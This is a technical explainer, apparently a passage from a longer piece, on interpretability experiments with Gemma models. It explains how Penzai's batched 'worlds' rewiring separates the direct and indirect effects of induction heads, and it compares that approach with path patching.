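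If the rewiring layer were outside the wrapper, on the stream itself, it would repeatedly overwrite world 1 with world 0 and erase the effect of the knock-out. If the experimenter rewired only the attention layers, the MLP layers in world 1 would read the direct stream, and their outputs would change because the heads' output was missing. The measured direct effect would then include paths through the MLPs.

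### Checking the wiring

Before knocking out any heads, the notebook runs the rewired model with both worlds intact. Both worlds should reproduce the ordinary model's predictions. The two streams start equal, and if $F'_\ell = F_\ell$ they receive the same addition at every layer, so they stay equal.

This check misses some mistakes. When the worlds are identical, it makes no difference which one a layer reads from, so any matrix whose rows each add up to 1 will pass. The check would catch a layer that receives no input, but not a wrong source world or a missing rewiring layer. It would also miss a layer that receives its input twice, because the normalisation that follows divides by the size of the input and so undoes the doubling.

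A knock-out in world 1 allows a stricter check, because world 0 should still match the ordinary model. If it doesn't, something is leaking from the direct stream into the indirect one. This check can also fail to detect a missing rewiring layer, because the omission may disturb only world 1. To find one, the experimenter can count the rewiring layers, which the notebook displays after inserting them, or compare the two streams just before the final normalisation, where they should differ by exactly $\Delta$.

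### From two worlds to four

The notebook's first real experiment knocks out the four heads in world 1 only. The model becomes somewhat less accurate but still copies fairly well near the end of the string. The later layers can evidently produce many of the right digits without the heads' direct contribution.

This doesn't show how well the direct path would do by itself. The direct path may also matter more or less when the indirect paths are closed. To find out, the notebook runs four worlds at once.

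Two of them serve as sources for the others. The original world is the ordinary model, and the fully ablated world is the model with all four heads knocked out. Each of these reads from itself. The two remaining worlds borrow their inputs:

| World | The four heads | Its layers read from | Matrix row | Stream before the final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | working | original | [1, 0, 0, 0] | $x^O$ |
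| Original, direct path ablated | knocked out | original | [1, 0, 0, 0] | $x^O - \Delta^O$ |
| Ablated, direct path restored | working | fully ablated | [0, 0, 0, 1] | $x^F + \Delta^F$ |
| Fully ablated | knocked out | fully ablated | [0, 0, 0, 1] | $x^F$ |

Each of the four worlds writes only to its own stream. $\Delta^O$ is what the four heads add beyond their BOS outputs when they read the original stream, and $\Delta^F$ is what they add beyond those outputs when they read the fully ablated stream.

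In the world with the direct path ablated, every layer receives the same input as in the ordinary model, so the later layers respond to the heads as usual, but the heads' outputs are missing from the final sum. The world with the direct path restored includes those outputs in the final sum, while its later layers behave as if the heads were absent.

The second and third columns of the matrix contain only zeros, so no layer in any world reads from the middle two worlds. A change in either of them can therefore reach the logits only by the direct path. The fully ablated world also provides a check on the wiring, since its predictions should match those of an unwired model with the same four heads knocked out.

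### Reading the four results

Suppose the four worlds give the correct digit logits of 10, 7, 4 and 2. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Indirect paths open | Indirect paths closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path open | 10 | 4 |
| Direct path closed | 7 | 2 |

Closing the direct path costs $10 - 7 = 3$ when the indirect paths are open and $4 - 2 = 2$ when they are closed. Closing the indirect paths costs $10 - 4 = 6$ or $7 - 2 = 5$, depending on the direct path. Neither effect has a single size, because each is a little larger when the other route is open. The interaction term measures this difference of differences:

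$$10 - 7 - 4 + 2 = 1 .$$

Knocking out the heads altogether lowers the logit by 8. Opening only the direct path accounts for 2 of this, opening only the indirect paths accounts for 5, and the remaining 1 appears only when both are open. The direct path's share of the total is therefore 25 per cent when the indirect paths are closed and 37.5 per cent when they are open. An experimenter who reports only one number for the direct path should say which state the indirect paths were in.

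If the interaction were zero, each route would have the same effect whether or not the other was open, and the four results would form a parallelogram, which is the notebook's hypothesis. A negative interaction would mean that each route adds less when the other is open, as if their contributions overlapped.

We can also use the same numbers to compute self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda measured as the change in the logit minus the change in direct effect. Here it is $-8 - (-3) = -5$. A negative value for helpful heads means that later layers do worse without them, which Rushing and Nanda call "downstream breakage". In the four-world experiment, the $-5$ is the indirect effect of 5 with its sign reversed.

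### Why probabilities mislead

The notebook first examines the probabilities and log-probabilities of the correct digits. The model can make accurate predictions with either path alone, which the notebook describes as another sort of compensation. Because the probabilities may be combining nonlinearly, the notebook then examines the logits.

The invented values 10, 7, 4 and 2 can be read as the correct digit's logit minus the average logit of all ten digits. If the nine wrong digits have equal logits and no other token gets any probability, the correct digit's probability in the four worlds is about 99.99, 99.6, 90.4 and 50.6 per cent. Closing the direct path lowers that probability by 0.4 percentage points when the indirect paths are open and by almost 40 when they are closed. Measured in probability, the two routes seem to be backups for each other, although their effects on the logits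 very nearly add.

Log-probabilities have the same problem in a milder form, since they too level off as the model becomes certain.

A raw logit, on the other hand, is hard to interpret alone, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no prediction. The notebook therefore uses

$$r_c = z_c - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9} z_d .$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the correct digit and $z_d$ is the logit of digit $d$, so any shift common to all ten digits cancels. If the heads only made it more likely that a digit comes next, $r_c$ would not change. Rushing and Nanda also centre their logits, but they subtract the average over the whole vocabulary, which would leave such an effect in the result. Because $r_c$ is linear in the logits, it adds no interaction of its own.

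However, an average can hide one strong competitor. Suppose that, after a 6, the heads raised the logits of 9 and 0, the two digits that follow 6 in the string, by 5 each. The relative logit of the correct digit would rise by 4, but the model would be no better at choosing between the two. For such positions, the gap between the correct digit and its closest rival would be a useful second measure.

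### What the notebook found

The differences in relative logits roughly form a parallelogram. The direct path has about the same effect whether the indirect paths are open or closed, and vice versa. Overall, the indirect paths do more than the direct path to raise the correct digit above the others.

This makes the notebook's remark about compensation less puzzling. McGrath and colleagues and other researchers measured compensation in which later layers change what they do after losing an input. That can't happen when the four-world experiment closes the direct path, because every layer still reads the original stream. Either path alone can support accurate predictions because it pushes the right digit so far ahead that the digit's probability has little room to rise when the other path opens too. The two paths are redundant on this task, but neither has to adjust when the other is missing.

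The total effect of the four heads is much larger than their direct effect, so on balance later layers strengthen what the heads contribute. In the Hydra study, by contrast, removing a layer usually did less damage than its direct effect suggested. Because the result here is for the four heads as a group, it doesn't rule out that some later layers weaken the signal or that the heads can replace one another.

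Penzai's notebook repeats the experiment on Gemma 2B, which has 18 blocks, knocking out one head in block 11 and two in block 14. The direct and indirect effects are again nearly additive, but this time the direct path matters more for most digits. The indirect paths are important for only a few digits, including a 0 and a 1 in the middle of the repeated string, which the model predicts less accurately when only the direct path remains.

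The notebooks don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the smaller model has only three blocks after its last critical head, compared with six in Gemma 7B, so fewer layers can build on the heads' output. But the two models also differ in other ways, and each result comes from a single digit string. The notebooks describe the work as exploratory, and their evidence for how nearly the effects add comes from inspecting the values at each position, without a summary figure or error estimate. The finding that the indirect paths dominate therefore applies to Gemma 7B on this string and may not hold for induction heads in general.

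### How the final normalisation mixes the paths

The authors name two likely sources of the remaining mismatch. The first is the final normalisation, which is the only nonlinear step that both paths share. The other normalisations don't cause this problem because they sit inside layers that read only from the source worlds, which makes them part of the indirect paths.

Write $s(y)$ for the size by which the final normalisation divides the stream $y$. The relative logit of the correct digit is then

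$$r_c = \frac{a \cdot y}{s(y)},$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector that depends on the unembedding matrix and on the digit in question. The top of the fraction is linear in $y$, so separate additions to the stream have separate effects on it. But each world has its own $s(y)$, which rescales everything in that world's stream, including parts that have nothing to do with the induction heads.

This can create an interaction that is absent from the streams. Suppose $a \cdot y$ is 11, 8, 5 and 2 in the four worlds, again with invented numbers. The effects add exactly, since $11 - 8 - 5 + 2 = 0$. If the original stream is 10 per cent larger than the other three, its relative logit becomes $11/1.1 = 10$ and the others stay the same. The interaction is now $10 - 8 - 5 + 2 = -1$, so the two paths appear to overlap.

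Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much the final normalisation can matter for a direct effect. They worked with GPT-2 Small and calculated the direct effect of each attention head on the correct token's logit in two ways. The exact way removes the head's output $c$ from the final stream $r$ and normalises again:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U .$$

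Here $\text{LN}$ is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The common shortcut keeps the normalisation scale from the unaltered run and applies it and $W_U$ directly to the head's output. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the shortcut's average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the exact effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 66 per cent.

Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed scale in place of every normalisation, and the error fell to zero. A control model fine-tuned without this change still had an error of 58 per cent, so the extra training alone did not remove it.

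The exact calculation corresponds to comparing Penzai's original world with the one whose direct path is ablated, except that Penzai replaces the head's output with the BOS output. The 49 per cent figure comes from single heads in a small model on general text, so it can't be assumed to hold for four important heads in Gemma. But it is large enough that experimenters should say whether a direct effect includes rescaling. Holding the scale fixed measures how far the heads' output pushes towards the right digit, while recomputing it, as in the four-world experiment, measures how the logit changes when that output is removed from the final sum.

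The notebook's next, more detailed experiment replaces the final normalisation with a linear approximation around the fully ablated world, so additions to the residual stream have additive effects on the logits. The authors expect this to change the relative differences between logits very little, but they don't report a comparison.

The approach of Baroni and colleagues avoids the approximation, but it requires making an altered version of each model an experimenter wants to study. They have done this for the GPT-2 family, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The altered models predict text almost as well as the originals, but their internals are only similar, so a path analysis of an altered model is indirect evidence about the original.

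### Messages from block 20 to block 21

The paper's other explanation is that the four heads are in two different blocks. The head in block 20 can influence the three heads in block 21, which can then write a different output directly to the final sum. This route is indirect for the head in block 20 because it passes through a later attention layer, but its last step is the direct path of the heads in block 21.

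The route through block 21 is complete only in the original world. When the direct path is ablated, the heads in block 21 receive the output of the head in block 20, but their response to it doesn't reach the final sum. When the direct path is restored, their output reaches the final sum, but they read from the fully ablated world, which lacks the block 20 head's output.

The streams in the four-world table show exactly where this contribution ends up. Before the final normalisation, the difference of differences is

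$$x^O - (x^O - \Delta^O) - (x^F + \Delta^F) + x^F = \Delta^O - \Delta^F .$$

The head in block 20 cancels out of this expression because nothing before it differs between the original and fully ablated worlds, so its output is the same in both. This leaves the change in the three outputs of block 21, caused by the message from block 20 and by the response of block 20's MLP layer to that message. If the three heads wrote the same vectors in both cases, the streams would form a parallelogram, and any interaction in the logits would have to come from the final normalisation.

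An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the head in block 20 knocked out in all four worlds and varying only the three heads in block 21. Those three run in parallel and would have the same input in every world, so $\Delta^O$ would equal $\Delta^F$ apart from any mismatch caused by the final normalisation. The model can still copy, since any one of the four heads is enough.

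Measuring the message itself would require a fifth world. The notebook leaves it as an exercise to find out whether the head in block 20 changes where the heads in block 21 attend. One way is to start from the world with the direct path restored and copy in those three heads' attention patterns from the original world. The rewiring layer can do this because its weights may differ from head to head. A change in the logit would show that the message affects the prediction through the patterns. Copying the three heads' values as well would make the final stream $x^F + \Delta^O$, and the comparison would then cover the whole message. The notebook runs neither test, so it remains unclear how much of the mismatch in Gemma comes from the message and how much from the normalisation.

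## Dividing the indirect effect among attention values, attention patterns and MLP layers

In Gemma 7B, the indirect paths do more than the direct path to raise the correct digit above the others, but this indirect effect combines value, routing and MLP paths. Penzai's notebook separates the three by running six worlds in one pass. The first world knocks out the four critical heads. The second restores them but blocks their output from reaching any later layer. Each world after that lets the output reach one more kind of input in the later layers, until nothing is blocked in the last world.

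### Opening one kind of input at a time

The four-world experiment rewired the input of whole layers, so a later attention layer received either everything the heads had written or none of it. The six-world experiment used separate rewiring layers for the inputs to the queries and keys, the values, and the MLP layers. Each input came from either the world's own residual stream or the fully ablated world.

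| World | The four heads | Queries and keys read from | Values read from | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully ablated | knocked out | own stream | own stream | ordinary |
| Direct path restored | working | fully ablated | fully ablated | same output as in fully ablated |
| Values restored | working | fully ablated | own stream | same output as in fully ablated |
| Queries and keys restored | working | own stream | own stream | same output as in fully ablated |
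| Linearised MLP layers restored | working | own stream | own stream | straight-line approximation, reading own stream |
| Original | working | own stream | own stream | ordinary |

The worlds are identical up to block 20, which contains the earliest of the four heads, so the rewiring makes a difference only in the last eight blocks, although the code inserts it in all 28. As a check, there should be 141 rewiring layers, with three for each attention layer, two for each MLP layer and one at the final normalisation.

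Each step from one world to the next is relevant to one of the notebook's four questions, but most steps also open paths that combine several uses.

| Step | Question | Mixed routes that open with it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the direct path | Do the heads push the prediction towards the right digit themselves? | None |
| Restore the values | Do later heads copy what the induction heads stored? | Chains in which several heads copy in turn, including from block 20's head through those in block 21 |
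| Restore the queries and keys | Does the output change where later heads attend? | Chains that combine copying and routing |
| Restore linearised MLP layers | Do later MLP layers use the output? | Every chain of MLP and attention layers, including attention changes that an MLP layer caused |
| Restore ordinary MLP layers | Does their use of it depart from a straight line? | The same chains, with the MLP layers' full response |

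The order of the steps produces these mixtures. When the values open, the MLP layers still give the outputs they had without the induction heads, so none of the signal can pass through them. The attention layers are already open when the MLP layers open, so an MLP layer that responds to the copied digit can change the values, queries and keys of later heads, and the experiment counts the whole result as an MLP effect.

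The invented example from the four-world experiment can be extended to six worlds. Its fully ablated world had a relative logit of 2, restoring the direct path raised this to 4, and the original had 10. Suppose the three new worlds give 5, 5.2 and 7. The steps are then

$$2 \;\xrightarrow{+2}\; 4 \;\xrightarrow{+1}\; 5 \;\xrightarrow{+0.2}\; 5.2 \;\xrightarrow{+1.8}\; 7 \;\xrightarrow{+3}\; 10 .$$

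Once the direct path is open, the indirect paths add 6 units, of which the attention values account for 1, the attention patterns for 0.2 and the MLP layers for 4.8. In this example, more than half of the MLP contribution appears only when the layers respond nonlinearly, as they normally do.

### Replacing an MLP layer with a straight line

To linearise a layer is to replace it with the straight line, or its equivalent in many dimensions, that touches it at one chosen input:

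$$f(b) \approx f(a) + f'(a)(b-a).$$

Here $a$ is the layer's input in the fully ablated world, $b$ is its input with the induction heads' signal included, and $f'(a)$ contains the slopes, the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. The linear approximation uses the layer's sensitivity at $a$, without the heads' signal, so it leaves out any change in sensitivity that the signal causes.

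Penzai's *LinearizeAndAdjust* layer performs this calculation. It takes two versions of the input, one to linearise around and one at which to evaluate the approximation, and the notebook supplies each through its own rewiring layer. In five of the six worlds the two versions are the same, so $b-a$ is zero and the layer behaves like the original. The same code can therefore close the path through the MLP layers in some worlds, approximate the layers in one and leave them unchanged in another. The layer uses a Jacobian-vector product, which computes $f(a)$ and $f'(a)(b-a)$ together without building the full matrix of derivatives. Johnson gives linearisation as an example of an edit that is hard to express in tools that only attach functions to fixed points in a model.

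Gemma's MLP layers are gated, which gives them two ways to depart from a straight line. From its normalised input $n$, such a layer computes two sets of features and multiplies them together:

$$\text{MLP}(n) = W_{\text{out}}\big[\phi(W_g n)\odot (W_u n)\big].$$

The features $W_u n$ are linear. The others pass through a function $\phi$ called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones almost to zero. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two sets of features are multiplied pair by pair, so each GELU output acts as a gate that determines how much of its linear partner gets through.

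Take one pair with gate input $g$ and linear feature $u$, and suppose the induction heads change them by $\delta g$ and $\delta u$. The linearised layer then predicts a change of

$$\phi'(g)\,u\,\delta g + \phi(g)\,\delta u .$$

The linear approximation leaves out the curvature of $\phi$ and the product of the two changes. In an invented example, $g$ rises from 1 to 2 while $u$ falls from 2 to 1. Since $\phi(1)$ is about 0.84 and the slope there is about 1.08, the predicted change is $2.16 - 0.84 = 1.32$. The real output goes from 1.68 to 1.95, a change of 0.27. The prediction is nearly five times the real change because it adds the effect of the larger $g$ as if $u$ were still 2.

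This formula also shows that the experiment doesn't quite separate the two cases the notebook introduces it with: an MLP layer that uses the copied digit only in its linear features, and one that uses it in its gates. The linearised layer includes the first term, $\phi'(g)\,u\,\delta g$, which is an effect of the gate, so a large linear step could come entirely from gates.

An extra world could separate the two. It would take the gates from the fully ablated world and the linear features from its own stream, which makes the layer exactly linear in its normalised input. This requires altering activations inside the layer. According to Penzai's *build_llamalike_feedforward*, the library builds these layers from simpler operations so that experimenters can do that.

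### Which normalisations stay nonlinear

The notebook also linearises the final normalisation, so that the contribution of one route can't rescale that of another. Leaving out the learned weights, if $x_F$ is the final stream in the fully ablated world, $s(x_F)$ its size and $\delta$ whatever another world adds to it, the linearised normalisation gives

$$\hat n(x_F+\delta) = \frac{x_F + \delta_\perp}{s(x_F)},$$

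where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ at right angles to $x_F$. The part along $x_F$ drops out because it would only make the whole stream longer, and normalisation undoes that. Every world now has the same divisor, so two additions to the stream have exactly additive effects on the logits.

This differs from holding the divisor fixed in the ordinary formula, which would keep the part of $\delta$ along $x_F$. The measured effects therefore still include some rescaling, but only to a first approximation. The change applies to all six worlds, so the logits in the "original" world are not exactly those of the unaltered model. Only the logits in the fully ablated world are exact, because $\delta$ is zero there.

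The normalisations inside the blocks stay nonlinear. In Penzai's notebook, the code that rewires queries, keys and values selects points inside the attention layer, after its normalisation. The code that linearises an MLP layer selects only the feed-forward part. Johnson likewise describes replacing only the feed-forward layer of a block with a linear one.

The rewiring comes after the normalisation, so a closed input receives the stream from the fully ablated world, already divided by the stream's size in that world. The direct-path step therefore contains nothing from later layers.

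An open input is less clean. In the world with values restored, a later head receives

$$\frac{x_F+\delta}{s(x_F+\delta)} .$$

If the induction heads make the stream 2 per cent larger, everything else that later heads copy shrinks by about 2 per cent. The value step includes this change, even though it doesn't come from later heads copying the induction heads' output. The step would therefore not be exactly linear, even with the attention patterns frozen.

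The "linear" MLP step is likewise linear only in the normalised input. It includes the curvature of every normalisation inside the blocks and of the softmax in later attention layers, since their patterns can change. The notebook doesn't measure how much this matters. An experimenter could test whether the steps change when each normalisation is linearised together with its MLP layer, or when its divisor is copied from the fully ablated world.

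### The results in Gemma 7B and 2B

The notebook averages the correct digit's relative logit over the second copy of the string, leaving out the first digit, and reports the approximate size of each step. It shows the values for individual positions only in figures. The Penzai notebook on the smaller model repeats the experiment with that model's three critical heads.

| Step | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2B |
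|---|---|---|
| Restore the direct path | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Restore later heads' values | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Restore queries and keys | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Restore linearised MLP layers | +3.7 | +2.5 |
| Restore ordinary MLP layers | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Sum of the rounded steps | +3.7 | +3.0 |

If the nine wrong digits stay equally likely, a rise of 1.5 on this scale multiplies the ratio of the right digit's probability to any wrong digit's by about five, and a rise of 3.7 multiplies it by about sixty.

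In Gemma 7B, the direct path accounts for about 40 per cent of the total effect. The two attention steps nearly cancel, leaving 0.2, and the MLP layers add 2.0 after the nonlinear correction. The answer to all four of the notebook's questions is therefore a qualified yes for this model. The heads contribute directly to the prediction, later heads copy their output, the output changes later attention patterns (though this makes the prediction worse), and the largest net indirect contribution comes from routes through MLP layers.

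The total divides differently in the smaller model, where half of it is direct, later attention heads add 0.7 and the MLP layers add 0.8. The half-and-half split is an average that hides the differences between digits seen in the four-world experiment.

#### Amplifying and dampening

The notebook suggests that later heads' values and the linear part of the MLP layers amplify the copied digit, while the nonlinear part of the MLP layers and changes in attention patterns dampen it and calibrate the predictions. It adds that the dampening may compensate for the redundancy among the four heads.

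The comparison between the two models supports only part of this explanation. In Gemma 7B, any one of the four heads is enough for copying, but Gemma 2B needs all three of its heads to copy confidently. If redundancy caused the dampening, it should be weaker in Gemma 2B. The effect through attention patterns does shrink, from −0.9 in Gemma 7B to −0.1 in Gemma 2B, but the effect through the nonlinear MLP step is −1.7 in both.

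For the block 20 head specifically, the notebook also suggests that the heads in block 21 may copy more strongly when that head is missing. They would do this by changing their own attention patterns, which the experiment allows only at the query and key step. The drop of 0.9 would then reflect an interaction among the four induction heads, and the heads in later blocks might play no part in it.

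The negative MLP step needs a more cautious reading because it is the error of a linear approximation, and its sign depends on the point where the slope is taken. For example, the square root rises by 1 between 1 and 4. The slope at 1 predicts a rise of 1.5, which needs a correction of −0.5, but the slope at 4 predicts a rise of 0.75, which needs a correction of +0.25. A negative correction therefore doesn't require a separate mechanism that dampens the effect. In Gemma, MLP layers that respond less and less as the copied digit's signal grows could also produce a large linear step followed by a negative correction. Approximation errors could also compound, since the linearised output of one block becomes part of the input to the next.

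Even so, the result helps explain why the four heads had much smaller gradients in the intact model than in the ablated one. Relative logits, unlike the log-probabilities behind those gradients, don't level off as the prediction approaches certainty, and every world here uses the same linearised final normalisation. So the correction of −1.7 must come from the layers after the heads. The notebook describes the MLP layers as very sensitive to the copied value in the ablated setting. When the heads work normally, the combined effect of these layers grows less than that sensitivity would predict.

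The nonlinear step also makes the logits more even from digit to digit. In both models, one position late in the second copy has an unusually low logit when the induction heads are ablated but a fairly normal one in the original world. This is the best evidence for calibration, although a response that levels off would also reduce the differences between positions.

An experimenter could check the result by working in reverse, starting with the original world, linearising the MLP layers around it and closing the routes one at a time. If the two nonlinear corrections had opposite signs, that would suggest the response levels off.

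### Whether MLP layers control copying

Further experiments in the same notebook test whether later layers respond to the induction heads only when the text repeats. They use batched rewiring for activation patching, which replaces an activation from a run on one text with the corresponding activation from a run on another. One world receives the doubled string, and another receives forty digits that don't repeat, beginning 67717010. A third receives one of these strings as input, but selected activations of its four induction heads come from the run on the other string.

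When the third world receives the doubled string but the heads take their values from the non-repeating one, the model confidently predicts the wrong digits. In the second half of the doubled string, it copies the first half of the non-repeating string, information that could reach it only through the patched values. This is strong evidence that the heads' values determine which digit the model copies when it is already treating the text as a repetition.

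The reverse experiment tests whether the four heads can make the model copy when there is nothing to repeat. The notebook runs the model on the non-repeating string but patches in the heads' attention patterns from the doubled one, which produces only a very faint trace of copying. Patching in their values as well makes the heads write exactly what they wrote during successful copying, but Gemma 7B still doesn't copy. Penzai reports a slightly stronger trace in Gemma 2B, but no confident copying there either.

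The notebook concludes that later MLP layers probably remove the heads' contribution, or at least don't amplify it, when the text isn't repeating. This fits the six-world result, in which the MLP layers supplied most of the indirect effect. But in the patched run, unlike in a real repetition, the later attention heads also read a stream without signs of repetition, and the induction heads in earlier blocks have nothing to copy. The experiment shows that the output of the four heads isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show which later layers make the difference.

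It would help to add another world that contains the patched heads but feeds the later MLP layers from the ordinary non-repeating world, so that they can't respond to the patch. If closing these routes raised the copied digit's logit, the MLP layers had been removing the signal, and if the logit hardly changed, they had just not amplified it.

### How the order of the steps affects the result

The effects measured in the five steps always add up to the difference between the first and last worlds, because each step begins where the previous one ended. Their sum therefore can't be used to tell whether the effects are independent. When two changes have a joint effect, the effect measured for the later change includes it.

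A single attention head provides an example. Its output is, apart from the output matrix, its attention pattern $A$ applied to its values $v$. If the induction heads change both, the new product is

$$(A+\delta A)(v+\delta v) = Av + A\,\delta v + \delta A\,v + \delta A\,\delta v .$$

The value step adds $A\,\delta v$, and the query and key step then adds the last two terms. The term $\delta A\,\delta v$ requires both changes, but the notebook's order assigns it entirely to the patterns. Suppose a later head gives the current position a weight of 0.2 without the induction heads and 0.5 with them. The value step counts only 0.2 of the copied output, and the query and key step counts the other 0.3. If the experimenter had opened the queries and keys first, the value step would have counted the full 0.5.

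The same thing can happen between attention and MLP layers. Suppose that, with the direct path open, later heads' values alone add 1 to the logit, MLP layers alone add 1.5, and both together add 4. (These are new invented numbers, and the attention patterns stay fixed.)

| Order | Values | MLP layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values first | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| MLP layers first | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Average of both orders | 1.75 | 2.25 | 4 |

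The MLP layers seem three times as important as the values if the values open first, but less important than the values if the MLP layers open first. The interaction term is $4 - 1 - 1.5 = 1.5$, and averaging the two orders gives each group half of it.

The average over every possible order is called the Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. With values $V$, attention patterns $P$ and MLP layers $M$, there are six orders. If $G$ is the relative logit with the listed routes open, the share of the values is

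$$\tfrac13\big[G(V)-G(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac16\big[G(VP)-G(P)\big] + \tfrac16\big[G(VM)-G(M)\big] + \tfrac13\big[G(VPM)-G(PM)\big].$$

This calculation needs eight worlds with the direct path open. The notebook's experiment already contains four of them: direct path restored, values restored, queries and keys restored, and original. An experimenter would have to add the other four, $P$, $M$, $VM$ and $PM$, treating the MLP layers as either closed or ordinary. All eight can run in the same pass as the fully ablated world, since each takes its inputs from that world or from its own stream.

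An average divides the joint effect fairly but doesn't describe what happens in any particular state of the model. In Gemma 7B, the attention patterns lowered the logit by 0.9 while the MLP layers were closed, but they might raise it once the MLP layers are open. The average could then be close to zero, so the separate results are worth reporting along with it. Without the extra worlds, the finding that later attention patterns dampen the copied digit has been shown only for a model whose MLP layers can't respond to the induction heads.

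### Worlds that would divide the groups further

The notebook still uses broad groups. It opens queries and keys together, treats all heads in the later layers alike, and restores the induction heads at every position at once. More worlds could separate these cases.

| To separate | Add these worlds | Compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from keys | One with only queries open and one with only keys open, both with values open | Values restored; queries and keys restored |
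| One later head from another | One for each later head, with only that head's values open | Direct path restored |
| The same position from later positions | One for each predicted digit, with the induction heads working only at the position that predicts it | Original |

#### Queries and keys

If the induction heads change both the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, the attention score becomes

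$$(q_i+\delta q_i)\cdot(k_j+\delta k_j) = q_i\cdot k_j + \delta q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot\delta k_j + \delta q_i\cdot\delta k_j .$$

A world with only the queries open includes the term in $\delta q_i$ alone, and a world with only the keys open includes the term in $\delta k_j$ alone. The last term appears only when both are open. The two new worlds form a two-by-two comparison with two existing ones, and the interaction term measures how much the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The difference can come from that last term or from nonlinearity in the softmax and later layers.

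The code needs only a small change. The notebook already has separate rewiring layers in front of the queries and the keys, but both receive the same instructions.

This comparison could also test the notebook's suggestion about block 21. The three induction heads there attend to the first copy of the string. The head in block 20 attends mostly to the BOS token during that copy, so knocking it out changes little at those positions and should leave the keys in block 21 almost the same. Any strong effect of the block 20 head on these three heads would have to come through their queries, at the current position. If that effect explains the drop of 0.9, most of the drop should appear in the world with only the queries open.

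A more direct test opens all queries and keys but copies the attention patterns of the three heads in block 21 from the fully ablated world. Penzai's documentation describes this way of freezing patterns, which places the rewiring layer after the softmax. If the drop disappeared, its cause would lie in block 21; otherwise, it would lie in heads elsewhere.

#### Individual later heads

In Gemma 7B, 112 attention heads come after block 20, sixteen in each of seven blocks. A rewiring layer can give each head its own source, but it must come after the value projection, where the heads have separate values. The smaller model needs another adjustment because all eight heads in a block share the same values. In its patching experiments, Penzai changes the step that combines attention patterns with values so that each head can receive a different version of them.

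Testing all 112 heads separately requires 112 worlds. An experimenter could instead open one block at a time, which takes seven worlds, and then test the sixteen heads in the block with the largest effect. This could miss a block in which one head raises the output for the correct digit and another lowers it by the same amount.

Opening one head alone also misses chains through two heads, because the second head is closed. The experimenter can include these chains by starting from the world with all values restored and closing one head at a time. The two tests correspond to placing the head first or last in the order, and a large difference between their results would show that the head works together with others.

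#### Positions

The four heads write to every position in the second copy. When the model predicts the next digit, a later head could use what they wrote at the current position or at an earlier one. The six worlds do not separate these two cases, although the notebook describes the value path as a later head attending to the current token and copying from it.

The current position may matter more for copying than the previous one, because the induction heads' output at the previous position predicts the digit that the model has now read. Where the string has 3 followed by 1, for example, the output at the 3 represents "1". The digit after that 1 is 0, so a head that copied the earlier output would usually support the wrong answer. The earlier output could still be useful, because a match between the predicted digit and the one that followed is evidence that the text is repeating.

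To measure what the four heads' outputs at earlier positions contribute, the experimenter can give the knock-out mask a position axis, leave the heads active only at the current position, and compare the result with the original world. Each of the nineteen predictions in the notebook's average needs its own world, because the current position for one prediction is an earlier position for the next. Using the same mask with either the value wiring or the query and key wiring, instead of the original world's, would show whether the effects of earlier positions come through copying or through changes in attention.

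## Running path tests with cached activations, edge patching and gradients

Most researchers trace paths without a worlds axis, either by storing activations from one run of the model and inserting them into the next, or by estimating the effect of an insertion from gradients. Their results often have the same names as those in Penzai's notebook but don't always cover the same paths.

### Path patching in four passes

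Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence with the right one of two names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, so the right name is "Mary". They measured success as the logit of the right name minus that of the other name, a difference that averages 3.56 in the unaltered model.

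Each test needs two texts: the original sentence and a new one with the same structure but three unrelated names. It also needs a sender, which is the head under study, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the residual stream after the last layer. The algorithm then makes four passes:

1. Run the model on the new text and store its activations.
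2. Run it on the original text and store those activations too.
3. Run it on the original text with the sender's output taken from the new text. Freeze every other head, which means holding its output at the value from pass 2, but let the MLP layers and normalisations recompute. Store the values that arise at the receivers.
4. Run it on the original text once more, insert the stored values at the receivers, and let everything after them respond normally.

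The change in the logit difference on the fourth pass measures how much the sender affects the output through those receivers. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of texts. The other heads are frozen on the third pass, so the sender's change can't reach the receiver through any of them. The algorithm tests a routing path when the receiver is a later head's queries. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the third pass already produces the patched stream, and the fourth only converts it to logits.

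Every test on the same pair of texts can reuse the first two passes, so testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads for its effect on the logits takes 146 passes instead of 576.

### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Wang and colleagues call a head's effect on the final residual stream its direct effect, although it includes every route that runs through later MLP layers and no other head, because the MLP layers recompute on the third pass. According to *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post on efficient patching methods, they grouped the routes this way because they expected attention heads to do most of a task that only requires moving information. But the task also depended on the MLP layers. GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first.

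For a head in block 21 of Gemma 7B, a direct effect in their sense would cover 128 routes. Penzai's direct path is one of them, and the other 127 pass through one or more of the seven later MLP layers.

The two tests can disagree about the same head. Suppose a head raises the correct logit by 2 along the direct path, and later MLP layers respond by lowering it by 1.8. Penzai's test gives 2, while the four-pass algorithm gives 0.2, so an experimenter ranking heads by the second number would probably discard this one. Such a case is quite plausible, since the Hydra study found that late MLP layers normally push a model's top prediction down. Another head might write something that has no effect on the logits until an MLP layer converts it into a rise of 2.5. That head would score 0 on Penzai's test and 2.5 on the four-pass algorithm.

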